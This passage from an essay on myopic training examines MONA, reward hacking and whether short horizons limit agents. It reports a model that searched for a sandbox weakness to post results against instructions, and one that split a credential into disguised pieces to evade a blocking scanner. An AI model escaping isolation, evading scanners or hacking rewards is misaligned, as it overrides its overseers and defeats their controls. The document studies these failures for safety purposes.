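They also cannot prove that a shorter horizon excludes a definite class of hacks, because an agent may take the first step of a long scheme if that step happens to bring an immediate reward. In their three-step example, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the first path because it prefers 1 to −1, and it earns 91 in total. A two-step agent takes the second path because it prefers 9 to −9, and it earns −91. More foresight makes the result worse here, and with other rewards it could just as well reveal a hack that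 one-step foresight misses.

Relying on approval limits the agent to learning strategies that the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mentioned a famous move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a mistake and understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For this reason, and because they thought the systems of the time could do only limited harm, they didn't recommend MONA for those systems.

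The language-model experiments with MONA provide little evidence of how much performance agents lose when their foresight is limited. The ordinary agents used their extra foresight to hack the reward, so MONA produced better work in the programming task. Measuring the loss would require tasks in which the reward is right and the best strategy is hard for an overseer to understand.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that myopic training should considerably reduce the scope for reward hacking, although it lowers performance and a very powerful agent could still exploit approval.

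### A follow-up with learned approval

In the grid world, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from an ideal policy, which a real overseer would not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead used approval from simple statistical models. One model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The agent's reward was the difference between these probabilities.

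| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm the team's report but don't replicate the experiment. Only the last row is a new result. The agent looks safe there, but it could hardly push a box into a hole and mostly failed at the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

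Heath also trained the agent for only 1,536 steps in this run, compared with about a million in the original. Most settings had a single run, so chance may have affected the numbers considerably. With longer training, the agent might learn the task, or it might learn to block the camera. Heath acknowledges that we can't tell which from this experiment.

### Short training and lasting goals

BoMAI pursues reward only within its current episode because a formula in its algorithm specifies that objective. A trained neural network contains no such formula. Training adjusts the network according to the rewards it earns within each episode, which is compatible with more than one goal. Similarly, a student who wants to pass this week's test and one who wants to become a surgeon in fifteen years may give identical answers, so a teacher couldn't tell their goals apart from their marks.

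In the same way, a network with a goal that extends far beyond the episode can earn full reward, as long as the goal never makes it perform worse within the episode. Training on short episodes therefore works against long-range goals only if they reduce the reward earned in those episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. MONA removes reinforcement learning's incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model may have acquired other tendencies elsewhere, for example from developers' attempts to give it a certain character. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model might learn to do its own optimising while it works, even if its training was myopic. Language models trained only to predict the next token, or piece of a word, write coherent paragraphs, they point out, so myopic training can evidently produce behaviour that is coherent over a much longer span.

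Training episodes can be short even when the objective has no end, so their length is also a poor guide to an agent's horizon. The Hopper robot in the section on fixed end dates, for example, had such an objective and learned from 200-step episodes to keep hopping for a million steps.

To test whether a language model's horizon affects how it acts, a researcher could give it a task in which the benefits of preparation come late, as in the stock example, and vary the number of steps left. If the model prepares more when more steps remain, the horizon affects its conduct in that kind of task, under those instructions. Fitting a discount curve to the model's choices between, say, $100 today and $110 in a month shows only how it answers questions about money. The model may be repeating what people typically say, and it won't receive the money in either case.

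### Working for a long time without planning far ahead

An agent can also be persistent without being far-sighted. Suppose each attempt to get around a restriction has a 2% chance of success. An agent that makes 60 attempts will get through about 70% of the time. It doesn't need to plan beyond the next attempt to do this, because it can follow the rule "if the task isn't finished, try something else".

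OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes conduct of this kind in an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only on Slack, a messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those instructions instead. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the software meant to isolate it, and published its results on GitHub.

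"Long-horizon" in the title refers to how long the model works. An hour of attempts at one task doesn't show that the model had goals that extended past the task, and a rule against planning beyond the task would not have prevented those attempts.

In another incident, which involved some planning, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and had its program reassemble them when it ran. Splitting the credential was useful only because the program would later reassemble it, so this resembles the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent, although the whole scheme fitted within a single task.

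OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The post gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

The monitor might become less reliable if developers also used its outputs as a reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning against a scanner can teach an agent to disguise what the scanner detects. OpenAI doesn't report how its model came to disguise the credential.

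OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept their conduct acceptable for longer. To the extent that forgetting caused the failures, a shorter planning horizon would not have helped.
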